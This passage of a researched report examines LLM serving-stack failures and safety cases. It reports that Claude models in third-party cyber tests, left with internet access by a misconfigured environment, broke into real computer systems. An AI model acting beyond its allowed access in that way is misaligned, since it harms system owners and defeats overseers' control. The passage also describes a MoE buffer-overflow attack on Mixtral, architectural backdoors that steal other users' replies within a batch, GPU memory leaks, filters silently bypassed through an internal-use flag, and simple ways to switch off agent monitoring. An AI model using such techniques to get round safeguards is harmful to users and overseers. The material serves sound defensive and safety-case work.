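The evidence is thin and comes mostly from one author and small models. Kadadekar warns against applying it to very large models, big clusters or temperatures above zero. Taken at face value, it suggests a small risk. A million prompts like those in the first test would produce about 1,600 changed verdicts, some in each direction. Kadadekar reports that quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time, had a much larger effect in companion studies. Kadadekar advises operators to test quantization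 first, then test refusals on the exact model, batch settings and kernels that will serve users.

(Batch prompting, in which a user puts several questions into one prompt, is a different practice. *Safety in Batches?* (2026) found that it weakens refusals, but there the model reads all the questions as a single text.)

### When one request can change another's answer

Rounding depends on how many requests share a batch. In some models their content can matter too. A mixture-of-experts model has layers made up of several specialist sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. To avoid wasting memory and computation, some versions limit the number of tokens that each expert accepts from a batch. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual limit as

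$$B_e=\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{k\,C\,B\,T}{n}\right)$$

where the batch contains B requests of T tokens each, every token goes to k of the n experts, and C is a margin that the operator chooses. If C is 1, the experts have just enough room when the tokens spread evenly among them. When an expert is full, further tokens skip it or go to a different one. A request near the end of the batch can therefore lose the expert it needs because requests ahead of it have taken the places.

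Hayes and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, showed that someone could cause this deliberately. They made Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer, answer "1" instead of "2" when asked for 1+1. The setup heavily favoured the attacker, because the researchers controlled the other seven requests in a batch of eight, placed the victim's request last, and could see the scores the model gave to possible next tokens. They also had to modify Mixtral, because the standard version doesn't limit how many tokens each expert processes and is not vulnerable.

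A small shift in probability was enough to change the answer. The model had not been trained to follow instructions, and before the attack it gave "2" a probability of 25.9% and "1" about 20%. When the researchers placed the same seven requests beside two similar sums, only one of the two answers changed.

The attack failed when the victim's request came first in the batch, or when each expert could take at least half the batch's tokens. Putting the requests in random order or choosing experts partly at random also stopped it. Only removing the limit is certain to work, which means setting C in the formula to at least n/k (4 for Mixtral) so that every expert has room for every token. The operator then gives up the saving that the limit was meant to provide. Hayes and colleagues called their experiment a toy and the practical risk to deployed models unclear.

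### A model altered to pass data between users

The danger is greater if the attacker can change the model before anyone deploys it. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov et al., 2025) considers an attacker who has altered the model's architecture, the sequence of operations that turns a prompt into a reply. The attacker might be an insider, or someone who converts a popular open model to another file format and republishes it. The rest of the serving stack works correctly, and the attacker then uses the service as an ordinary customer whose requests share batches with other people's.

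Under these assumptions, the altered model could give the attacker another user's reply or replace that reply with one the attacker chose. Both attacks worked every time because the added operations copy data directly from one user's place in the batch to another's. A less direct method, tested on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, pushes another user's reply in a chosen direction. With the best configuration for each model, it made the model repeat the user's prompt in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and the wording, and refuse in every trial. An attacker does not normally control who else is in the batch, so targeting a particular person would be hard.

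The team built a checker that looks for such leaks before a model goes into service. It numbers the users in a batch and attaches two numbers to every value in the calculation, the lowest and the highest of the users whose data influenced that value. When an operation combines two values, the checker combines their labels:

$$(a_1,b_1)\star(a_2,b_2)=\bigl(\min(a_1,a_2),\ \max(b_1,b_2)\bigr)$$

A value that depends only on user 3 carries the label (3, 3). If the model mixes it with something from user 5, the result carries (3, 5). Later operations can never make the two numbers equal, so the mixing is still visible at the end. The model passes if every part of each user's reply carries only that user's number. Two numbers are enough for any batch size because the checker only has to detect that data was mixed, not identify whose data it was.

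Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It proved that 361 kept users' data separate and found that 269 did not. It reached neither result for the other 1,050. The checker works only when the sizes of all the arrays are fixed in advance, and it needs a rule for every operation in the model.

The 269 leaks were accidental, and all came from a technique called dynamic quantization. To store numbers as whole values from 0 to 255, the software measures the range of the numbers in front of it and divides that range into equal steps:

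$$s=\frac{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}{255}$$

In these models, the software measured the range across the whole batch. If one user's numbers lie between −1 and 1, the steps are about 0.008. If another request in the batch contains a 10, the steps grow to about 0.043, and the software rounds the first user's numbers more than five times as coarsely. One person's prompt can therefore slightly change another person's reply. Küchler and colleagues think this would be difficult to exploit.

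Neither research team reports its kind of attack occurring outside the laboratory, and the scan of public files found no deliberately altered models. Küchler and colleagues expect most of the risk to come from people who republish other developers' models, since code review at the leading AI companies may deter insiders. They recommend that operators get models from trusted sources and run the checker, which took less than half an hour even for the most complex files.

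Its proof covers only the input size that the checker examined, so an operator must check every version of the model it deploys. The proof also assumes that the software around the model handles batches and caches correctly, and it does not cover timing. A model could pass the check and still run behind a proxy that sends replies to the wrong customers.

### Data left in GPU memory

Requests can also leave data on a GPU that another program may read. Each GPU has a small, fast region called local memory, where programs keep numbers they use repeatedly. In September 2023 the security company Trail of Bits reported that some makers' GPUs did not clear this memory between programs, and it published the flaw on 16 January 2024. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* explains that the next program could read what was left, even if the two programs belonged to different users.

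The researchers tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a graphics card for desktop computers. The card has 84 processing units with 64 kilobytes of local memory each, and the model has about 33 layers. If each layer leaves the memory full, the total for one query is

$$84\times65{,}536\times33\approx1.8\times10^{8}\ \text{bytes}$$

which agrees with the roughly 181 MB that Trail of Bits reported. This was enough for a second program on the computer to reconstruct the model's replies, with occasional wrong, missing or repeated words.

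The demonstration relied on a model with public weights, and the researchers had replaced one of the serving program's routines with their own. The attacker also had to run a program on the same machine while the victim was using the model, which a customer who can only send prompts to a hosted model cannot do. The risk arises when an operator lets strangers run their own software on a shared GPU, or when a malicious program is already on someone's computer.

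Trail of Bits saw the leak on shared Linux servers and on desktop computers, including between containers, which operators use to keep programs apart. It thought many cloud services were probably safe, because they rarely let customers share a GPU in this way, but it had no conclusive evidence. Victims have almost no way to detect an attack afterwards, because GPUs do not normally log attempts to read leftover memory.

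The table gives the position of the GPU makers when Trail of Bits published its findings.

| GPU maker | Position in January 2024 |
|---|---|
| Apple | Fixed in its newest chips, the A17 and M3, and apparently on one older iPad; a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still leaked |
| AMD | Still affected; AMD was looking into mitigations |
| Qualcomm | A firmware update fixed some devices; others may still have leaked |
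| Imagination | Google had found the leak on some of its GPUs; a software release in December 2023 contained a fix |
| Nvidia and Arm | Not affected, according to both companies |
| Intel | Trail of Bits found no leak on the hardware it tested |

Earlier academic work had found similar leaks in Nvidia's GPUs, which may be why its current ones do better. Trail of Bits did not report tests of Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, both of which Anthropic uses for Claude.

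The proper fix is for the GPU to clear local memory whenever a program finishes, before another program can run. One driver for AMD's GPUs already cleared the memory, but in a separate step, so another program could run first. Users could protect themselves by making every GPU program clear its local memory before it ends, but that is impractical for most people because the relevant code is deep inside libraries they did not write. A simpler option is for operators not to share GPUs between people who do not trust one another.

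### The Ollama memory flaw

Cyera's advisory *Bleeding Llama*, published on 5 May 2026, describes a flaw that the security company found in Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own hardware. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, a malformed model file could make versions of Ollama before 0.17.1 read past the end of the memory set aside for the file. A sender on another machine could then obtain the data beyond it, which might include other users' conversations, an application's hidden instructions, and keys to other services.

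This was ordinary server memory, not GPU memory. Many companies run Ollama as a shared assistant for their staff, so one program holds many people's text at once. Cyera points out that coding agents that use Ollama are also at risk, because the files they read and their tools' output pass through the same memory.

An attacker needed only a network connection to the server, not a password, so the danger depends on how many servers strangers can reach. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 were on the public internet. It also wrote that Ollama accepts connections from other computers by default, but this is probably wrong. According to NVD and Red Hat's record *CVE-2026-7482*, a default installation accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, cites Ollama's own documentation to the same effect. The exposed servers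 are therefore probably ones whose owners changed the setting. NVD notes that Ollama's documentation describes this change and that many people make it.

The number of exposed servers is also uncertain. Cornelißen reports that another security company, Rapid7, scanned the internet on 10 November 2026 and examined 7,675 open Ollama servers, about a fortieth of Cyera's figure. Owners may have closed some servers in the meantime, but the two companies probably also counted differently. Rapid7 found signs of outsiders on 4,209 of the servers (54.8%), such as models that strangers seemed to have loaded. These signs have no known connection to the memory flaw, but they show that strangers find and use open servers.

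The flaw scores 8.8 (high) under version 4 of the CVSS scale and 9.1 (critical) under version 3.1. The critical rating is easier to defend than the one for Google's misrouting fault, because an attacker could trigger the Ollama flaw at will. But it depends on Red Hat's doubtful assumption that an attack could seriously disrupt the server. Red Hat's written explanation describes the disruption as limited. With a low availability rating, the formula used earlier for Google's fault gives 8.2, which is high rather than critical. Red Hat calls its scores preliminary.

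Cyera's account and the two official records include no confirmed data theft through the flaw. Ollama's developers fixed it by making the software compare a model file's declared size with the amount of data it contains. Cyera, which sells data-security software, advises owners to install the update, require a login and block outside access. If strangers could reach a server before it was updated, Cyera recommends that the owner assume the passwords and keys in its memory have leaked and replace them.

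## Safety filters that did not run, May 2025 to April 2026

For eleven months, about 50,000 people could use Claude without the filters that Anthropic believed were blocking help with biological weapons. A setting in the serving stack had turned off both the filters and their logging on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. Claude itself worked as trained, and its replies reached the right people. Anthropic disclosed the gap on 14 August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026), which The Next Web quotes.

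### Who had unfiltered access

The filters are safety classifiers, which Anthropic first deployed with its models in May 2025. Anthropic was concerned about what it calls CB-1 capability, a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Under its safeguards plan, one set of classifiers blocks dangerous exchanges as they happen, and a more powerful set looks offline for attempts to trick the first. The plan also lets some users work with the blocking turned off.

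The unfiltered exchanges came from workers, not customers. Anthropic uses data-work platforms to find people who choose between the model's answers, evaluate its safety and try to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming), according to the system card for Claude Fable 5, a document that describes the new model and its tests (Anthropic, 2026). Such workers generated about 133 million exchanges over the eleven months, or roughly 2,700 each. The missing filters would hardly matter for workers who only rated a fixed set of answers, because they could not ask the model anything, but the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations.

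Anthropic left the vetting of these workers to the outside vendors that employed them. It now says that many of these vendors could not have screened out even CB-1 attackers, the individuals or small groups with limited resources whom the filters exist to stop. It adds in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Red-teamers ask dangerous questions as part of their job, so one with bad intentions would have been hard to identify.

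### One switch for the filter and its log

The cause was a flag, a marker attached to requests, that Anthropic meant only for internal use. An essay on the report, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), describes it more narrowly as a setting for internal testing, but the other accounts agree on internal use. Researchers sometimes need such a flag to see what a model does without its filters. It is less clear how the flag came to cover the contractors, but they shared infrastructure with Anthropic's own teams, so the software may have treated both groups as internal.

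The flag stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and also turned off logging. Anthropic wrote that dangerous traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Turning off logging may have seemed sensible when the flag was designed, because alerts about Anthropic staff doing their jobs would have wasted reviewers' time. When Anthropic later searched the conversations for dangerous biological content, 63% of the transcripts it found came from its own teams.

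For a failure to stay hidden, the filter has to be off and the alarm has to be silent:

$$P(\text{hidden failure})=P(\text{filter off})\times P(\text{alarm silent}\mid\text{filter off})$$

Suppose a filter is mistakenly off on one in 100 paths through the serving stack, and a separately controlled alarm also fails one time in 100. Then the filter is off without an alarm on one path in 10,000. If one switch controls both, the alarm never sounds when the filter is off, and the figure rises to one in 100. Anthropic nominally had several protections, but a mistake with this flag disabled them together.

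A separate log would not have been enough by itself, because a log that records only dangerous exchanges is also empty when nobody asks anything dangerous. To be suspicious of an empty log, staff need to know how many alerts to expect. Anthropic's later search gives a rough idea. It found 440 high-risk transcripts that did not come from its own teams, or about λ = 1.3 a day. If alerts arrived independently at that rate, the chance of none in t days would be

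$$P(0)=e^{-\lambda t}$$

which for a week is about one in 10,000. Red-teaming probably comes in bursts, so real alerts would be less even, but a whole month without one should have worried anybody who was looking at the contractors' traffic separately. Among the alerts from Anthropic's customers, one or two missing each day would have been invisible.

An easier method is to compare the number of exchanges the classifiers have checked with the number the model has answered, which doesn't require guessing how common dangerous requests are. On the feedback platforms, the first number would have been zero and the second would have reached 133 million. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* suggests a version of this in which an independent service issues a receipt for each request, recording the version of the settings in force, and software checks that the receipts match what the system processed.

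The essay also recommends periodically sending filters a known violation to see whether they catch it. The test has to take the same path as the traffic it is meant to protect. If Anthropic had sent one every day through an ordinary customer's account, the filters would presumably have caught it each time, even though the contractors' traffic went unchecked for eleven months. The essay acknowledges that such checks need upkeep and have blind spots.

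The contractors could in principle have noticed that nothing was blocking them, but the people most likely to trigger the filters were red-teamers, who were paid to draw out harmful answers and may not have found it strange when they succeeded.

### The search through the old conversations

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could review them afterward. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people sent during the period, with instructions to flag harmful biological content, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. GitHub could not do a similar review after the Copilot misdeliveries of 2025 because it does not log model replies.

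| Origin of the high-risk transcripts | Number | Read by staff, according to The Next Web |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None mentioned |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in these 92 transcripts, but they found a handful of conversations that were potentially dual-use (the information could serve harmful as well as legitimate ends).

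The result is reassuring about the 62 but less so about the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If 35 of those had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about 5% of the time. A fuller reading would have been most useful for this group, because a malicious contractor would have done best to take a red-teaming job. It would have meant reading only 348 more transcripts. Everything outside the 1,197 depends on Sonnet 5's judgement, and The Next Web gives no estimate of how often the model would miss a dangerous conversation.

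Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) agrees that long interactions are probably more dangerous, but he thinks a single exchange could also greatly help a group that is stuck on one particular problem. This is a fair objection to relying on length, though it is not evidence that anyone received such help.

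Anthropic wrote that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This inference is right. The gap showed that this kind of mistake happens and that one can continue for most of a year without triggering an alert, so the absence of alerts from Anthropic's other systems became weaker evidence that they were working.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic found after the report's cut-off date of 15 July that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models. That failure was in training, not in the serving stack, but again nobody had noticed that a filter was not working properly.

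### The risk report of February 2026

Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* (2026) on 24 February, about nine months into the gap. Its summary lists the protections on the more capable models, including real-time classifiers, fixes for any jailbreaks the company finds, and manual vetting of users it exempts from the classifiers. With those in place, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon "very low but not negligible".

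The feedback platforms lacked the first of these protections. In effect they lacked the third too, because the contractors were exempt even though nobody at Anthropic had decided they should be. The February assessment of the protected models is mostly about jailbreaks, which is a natural focus if the worry is that someone will trick the filter, but the contractors' requests did not go through a filter. Mowshowitz writes that if someone told him they had got past Anthropic's classifiers, he would now think there was a good chance that their requests had never gone through them.

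In August Anthropic wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. The February claims about classifiers may well have been accurate for the traffic the company had considered, so a safety argument has to establish what traffic it covers. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentator calls the revision a "quiet retroactive downgrade". The revision was easy to miss because most press coverage led with the rating for risk from misaligned models, which had also gone from very low to low. The Next Web considered the classifier gap the most serious problem in the August report.

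Anthropic could have mentioned the gap earlier, in the Fable 5 system card, which came out in June after the gap closed in April. The card discusses the feedback workers and separately states that the biological and chemical classifiers "have been deployed with all recent frontier models", but neither passage mentions that the classifiers had not run on the workers' traffic. The card also rates the risk from known weapons as "low but still not negligible" and refers readers to the latest Risk Report for the reasons, although that report had called the risk very low. The new wording may reflect the gap, or the fact that Fable 5 was a more capable model. Some delay is reasonable while a company works out what happened, and announcing a gap like this before closing it would be dangerous, but neither reason seems very strong four months after the gap closed.

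### How serious it was

The gap affected only the feedback platforms, so it did not let customers' requests bypass the classifiers. The contractors had passed some vetting, though much of it was poor, and the review found no clearly concerning misuse.

Another incident on the same platforms makes the vetting look worse, because some contractors abused their access. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software call the models directly, and were using models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models. The contractors could use it without biological classifiers for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody obtained model weights or customer data. Mowshowitz thinks these contractors are unlikely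 to have been after weapons and worries more that they were copying the model's abilities into another model. The classifier gap ended in the same month, and investigating one problem may have led Anthropic to the other, but neither The Next Web nor Mowshowitz connects them.

Mowshowitz mainly criticizes how long mistakes like the internal-use flag last and the scale at which they operate. The report still left him with a moderately better view of Anthropic, assuming the company was not omitting the worst, because he had expected mistakes at least this bad and had not expected it to disclose them all. Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, which could mean that rivals have no such gaps or have not looked for them.

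Outsiders have not checked Anthropic's account of the gap. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, covers a different section of the August report and relies entirely on the company's internal version of the text. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an outside review of the whole report but had not done so when the report came out. An outside reviewer with the transcripts could have settled the doubt about the red-teaming sample in a few days.

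### Controls on internal inference

Restoring the classifiers in April closed the gap on the feedback platforms, but another flag could still cause the same failure elsewhere. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it was building controls on its internal inference to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than intended. It also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its strongest models.

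These controls were Anthropic's response to incidents in cybersecurity tests by outside organisations, and it did not present them as a repair of the classifier gap. The Claude models in those tests ran with their cyber safeguards deliberately turned off. The UK AI Security Institute reported one incident from its own testing. In the other three, a misconfigured third-party test environment had left the models with internet access, and they broke into real computer systems. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. The contractors' filters had similarly depended on a single setting.

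The controls would help most if they covered every request with an internal-use flag, whoever sends it. Anthropic describes them as applying to its own employees and to agents, but the 133 million exchanges came from contractors, most of whom were simply chatting with the model.

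## What a safety case should say about the serving stack

Anthropic's February 2026 risk assessment assumed that its filters ran wherever people could use its more capable models. That assumption was false for the contractors' platforms. Companies that run reactors, railways and aircraft write up such assessments as safety cases, which are arguments that should make assumptions like this one explicit.

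### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965. The paper stresses that engineers should start the case during design and maintain it until they decommission the system. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which limits a case to "a given application in a given environment".

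A safety case begins with a top claim that could be false, such as "this service will not help a novice make a biological weapon". Nobody can test that directly, so the writer splits it into smaller claims until each is testable, attaches evidence to each, and argues that together they establish the top claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also requires the case to state the conditions under which it holds, and the top claim to concern an outcome. "We tested the model with the best available methods" does not meet the second requirement, because it describes a process and could be true of a dangerous system.

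Splitting a claim also shows how doubt adds up. If the top claim needs several smaller claims to be true, and the chance that claim i is false is eᵢ, then

$$P(\text{all true})\ \ge\ 1-\sum_i e_i$$

If a safety case depends on four claims that each have a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80%. A writer who examines only one of them and leaves the other three unstated will report 95% confidence.

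How much the serving stack matters depends on the kind of safety case. An inability case argues that the model lacks a dangerous skill. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) outlines one for hacking. Server faults seldom make a model more skilled, so faults after release are less likely to undermine this kind of case than faults during testing. If the test servers dropped likely tokens, as Anthropic's servers did in 2025, the model would score worse than it should, and its developer might conclude too early that it was harmless.

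Once a model can cause the harm in question, its safety case has to rely on refusals and filters, and therefore on the serving stack that runs them.

### What published cases cover

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches a case of the second kind. It assumes that the developer needs one month to notice a growing risk and change the deployment, and calls that figure an arbitrary placeholder. Real faults give some idea of how long a developer might need. Anthropic took 15 days to fix the bug that discarded Claude's reasoning in 2026, and 30 days to deploy a fix for the routing fault of 2025. Google's misrouting of Claude replies lasted at least 47 days, and the filter gap lasted eleven months. A month is therefore optimistic for faults that raise no alarm, and the figure is presumably meant to be replaced with a measured one in a real safety case.

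In the February report, Anthropic wrote that it periodically inventoried its models across the products and platforms through which people reach them. It also sent identical test prompts to Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to check that the filters blocked the same content on each. In a footnote, it judged that a period in which the filters that check replies went down while the model kept answering would be somewhat worse than one in which a universal jailbreak was available. It expected such outages to be rare.

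These are the right precautions, but they did not reveal the gap because the tests covered three environments and the feedback platforms were not among them. Apart from a product for US government users with security clearances, the report listed a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions from the filters and a few hundred other exempt users. There were roughly 50,000 contractors, nearly five times the number of exemptions on that list.

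Other published assessments leave out the serving stack, sometimes for good reasons. The *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025) covers only harm caused mainly by the model's own actions. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, not its section on weapons, which relied on the filters.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers objected that test results for one version of a model do not carry over to later versions unless the company controls and records what it changes. They meant updates to models, but the same reasoning applies to a new sampler or routing rule. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that traditional cases rely on the same inputs producing the same outputs, and that the owner of an AI system may not control updates to the model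 inside it. The owner may not control the serving stack either, as with Copilot, whose owner did not control Google's proxies.

The published arguments cover the serving stack unevenly. Anthropic tested whether the filters worked on its main commercial platforms, but the arguments include much less about whether the served model still behaves like the tested one, or whether customers' data stays separate.

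### Four premises behind one claim

A safety case might claim, "For the next six months, nobody will get help from the deployed service that substantially raises their chance of making a known biological weapon." Its main evidence might be an exercise in which skilled testers spent weeks trying to get such help and failed. To infer the claim from that exercise, the writer needs at least the four premises in this table.

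| Premise | What broke it | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model that answers users behaves like the one the testers faced | Anthropic's routing and sampling faults, 2025 | Tests through the production path; comparisons across hardware; attestation; inference verification |
| The filters check every path to the model | The contractors' platforms, 2025–26 | Planted test requests on every path; counts of checked and answered requests |
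| Each tenant's requests and replies stay separate | ChatGPT's account cache, 2023; Google Cloud's proxies, 2025 | Ownership checks; separate caches |
| Somebody notices a failure in time | All of these, to some degree | Alarms independent of the safeguard; rehearsed failures |

Separation between tenants is the premise least connected to this claim. It would most likely matter if a reply to an exempt user, such as a vetted scientist, went to a stranger, who would then have a dangerous answer that the filters let through by design. At the rate GitHub reported for Copilot, about nine in a million replies to exempt users would go to the wrong person. The recipients would be random customers, hardly any of whom would want such an answer. A fault that attached one customer's exemption to another customer's requests would be much worse, though no company has reported one. For a claim about privacy,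 separation would be the most important of the four premises.

### How many test requests it takes

The simplest way to check the served model is to send test requests through the same proxies, routers and machines that customers use. If a fault affects a share p of requests at random, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of meeting it is

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

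| Fault | Share of requests affected | Chance that 1,000 tests meet it | Tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to Copilot users misdelivered by Google | 0.00092% | 0.9% | 326,000 |
| Claude's routing fault on Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% | Under 0.4% | Over 748,000 |
| Claude's routing fault on Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 83% | 1,700 |
| Claude's routing fault on Anthropic's service, at first | 0.8% | 99.97% | 373 |
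| No filter on a path | 100% | 100% | 1 |

A thousand tests without a failure rule out only faults that affect more than about 0.3% of requests. A service that answers ten million requests a day could pass all of them and still mishandle nearly 30,000 requests a day.

Repeating the tests makes an operator more likely to catch a fault. An operator running 1,000 tests a day for the 44 days of the Copilot exposure would have had a 33% chance of encountering the fault. At 10,000 tests a day, the first misdelivery would have appeared after about 11 days on average. But these figures apply only if the tests resemble customers' traffic. Google's fault depended on an optional header, so tests without that header might never have triggered it.

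The calculation also assumes that each request is routed independently, but Claude's router tended to keep a conversation on the same server. If an engineer had sent the 1,000 tests as 20 conversations of 50 messages, and the router had chosen a server once per conversation, the chance of encountering the 0.8% fault would have fallen from 99.97% to 15%. Testers should open a new conversation for each request, preferably from different accounts and regions.

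Tests can also encounter a fault without revealing it. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, about eight of the 1,000 tests would reach the wrong servers, far too few to visibly change the average score. Detecting the change would take about 250,000 runs under the assumptions used earlier for Claude's routing fault.

A misdelivered reply is much easier to recognise if each test asks the model to repeat a unique code, because a reply without the code is then suspicious. The model will occasionally forget the code, so somebody has to look at replies without it, but this is a far better test than asking whether a reply seems odd. Safety tests fall between these two methods. A refusal that becomes an answer is easy to spot in one reply, but some such failures usually occur even when the serving stack is working.

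### Comparing machines and checking replies

The final answer hides much of what happens inside a serving engine, so engineers can compare intermediate results. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that runs a suspect engine beside a trusted one and looks for the component where their intermediate results diverge. On 17 real bugs from vLLM and SGLang that lowered quality without raising an error, the tool identified the right component at the first attempt 80% of the time, at about $30 per case. It also found four new bugs that the engines' developers confirmed. The tool is for diagnosis, so somebody must already suspect a fault and have a trusted version for comparison.

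Comparing only the text of replies takes fewer resources. Kadadekar found that the models whose text changed most with batch size were also the ones whose refusals changed most. But it is hard to tell how much a change matters, because harmless rounding also changes text. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) altered single bits in a cached system prompt that many requests shared. For 13 of the 16 bit positions in a number, the replies changed but stayed coherent. The experiment assumed an ideal fault at a chosen bit, so it measures how bad such an error could be, not how often one occurs.

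In a follow-up, *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) measured how often the altered replies were wrong, again with Qwen3-8B on vLLM. With one kind of bit flip, 2.3% of the changes turned a correct answer into a wrong one on a set of programming problems, and 59% did so on a set of short factual questions. These errors occurred on requests that the model sometimes got wrong even without the fault. Borderline requests are therefore probably the most important ones to include in safety tests. A model that refuses a blatant request every time may still refuse it on a faulty server, so a test made up of blatant requests could miss the fault.

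Inference verification checks replies that real users received. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model on the prompt and finished reply to find how probable each token was. Suppose the copy is 95% sure of the next token at 1,000 positions. A correct server that samples at the usual temperature will choose a different token at about 50 of them, give or take seven. If a fault like Anthropic's removes the top token at 3% of positions, the number rises to about 79, which is very unlikely to be chance. The same fault might barely move a benchmark score, because the model often recovers from a wrong word. Reading a finished reply takes one prefill pass, so checking a small sample of traffic takes little compute.

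But the method tests only whether the reply fits the prompt that reached the model. The Claude Code bug of 2026 would have passed, because the program had deleted the model's reasoning from the history and the model responded correctly to what was left. A misrouted reply would pass too. If the trusted copy uses the same faulty compiler as the server, its errors may match the server's. The verifier also needs the text, which the provider cannot store for customers with zero-retention agreements. For those customers, the check would have to run before the service discards the reply.

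Hardware attestation shows only which software a machine is running. The chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Someone elsewhere can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with an approved list. This could show a customer that a cloud company had not substituted a cheaper model or an unapproved version. It would not have caught Anthropic's August 2025 faults, because Anthropic itself had approved and deployed the bad configuration. It would not have caught the missing filters either if the approved software already contained the rule that honoured the internal-use flag.

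This evidence describes the stack only as it was when tested, so the case should record which versions of the sampler, compiler, routing rules and filter settings the tests covered, and specify which changes invalidate the results. Anthropic considered the load-balancing change of 29 August 2025 routine, so a rule that reopens the case only after "major" changes would not have applied to it. Developers can rerun a small set of borderline refusals and a token-level comparison after every deployment, though they cannot repeat a full red-team exercise each time.

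### Covering every path

Testing filters by path matters because an attacker needs only one that is open. If a share wᵢ of attempts goes through path i, and an attempt there succeeds with probability rᵢ, the overall success rate is

$$R=\sum_i w_i r_i$$

Suppose attempts succeed 1% of the time on filtered paths and 50% of the time on an unfiltered one. If 1% of attempts take the unfiltered path by accident, R rises only from 1% to about 1.5%. An attacker who knows about the path will always take it and succeed half the time. The case should therefore report the worst path as well as the average.

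*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) shows that a test can credit the wrong filter. In its evaluation of safeguards for AI biology assistants, two set-ups built on an Opus model appeared to distinguish hazardous requests from legitimate ones. Almost all of that ability came from blocking by the model's provider, which contributed 55.3 points on the study's scale, while the filters added afterwards contributed −4.3 and 0.0. An application developer who had tested only the finished product could have believed that a filter worked when it did not help, and would have discovered this only after moving to a provider that did not block. The paper concludes that evaluators should test the path people actually use rather than rely on which filter is nominally in place.

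Planted test requests do this for one path at a time, and a single request is enough when the filter is off for everything. Compiling the list of paths is harder. A company that starts from its list of products will miss anything it does not think of as a product, as Anthropic missed the feedback platforms. It is safer to start from the machines that run the model and list every system with permission to call them. Comparing the number of replies the machines produce with the number the filters have checked is then an independent test of whether the list is complete.

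Deployed filters can also become less accurate while running normally, because usage shifts and attackers adapt. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proposes an early-warning signal for this decline, based on the classifier's internal state, and presents it as part of a safety case. However, the signal cannot warn about traffic that never reaches the classifier.

### Finding out whether anyone would notice

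An alarm is useful evidence only if no single mistake can disable both it and the safeguard, and the contractors' flag disabled both. In the February report, Anthropic wrote that it had given less priority to offline monitoring, the slower checks on stored conversations, because it had not found the results actionable enough. Those checks could have been a separate alarm if they had covered the contractors. Independence is also a problem for Anthropic's monitoring of agents used by its own staff. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, there are still some simple ways to switch that monitoring off, though the company says several of its models did not mention them when asked to guess the system's most important weaknesses.

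The best way to show that people would notice a failure is to cause one on purpose. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends injecting controlled faults into realistic workflows to see whether the wider organisation detects, contains and recovers from them. An operator could switch off the filter on one test path, without warning the staff who watch the alarms, and time how long they take to respond. The measured time could then replace the month that the example safety case had to assume. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) gives most weight to safeguards that a developer regularly tests adversarially. Drills cover only the failures that somebody thought of, and nobody at Anthropic had thought of this one. Even so, a drill on any path that carried the same flag would have revealed that the flag silenced the log.

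### Checking who owns the data

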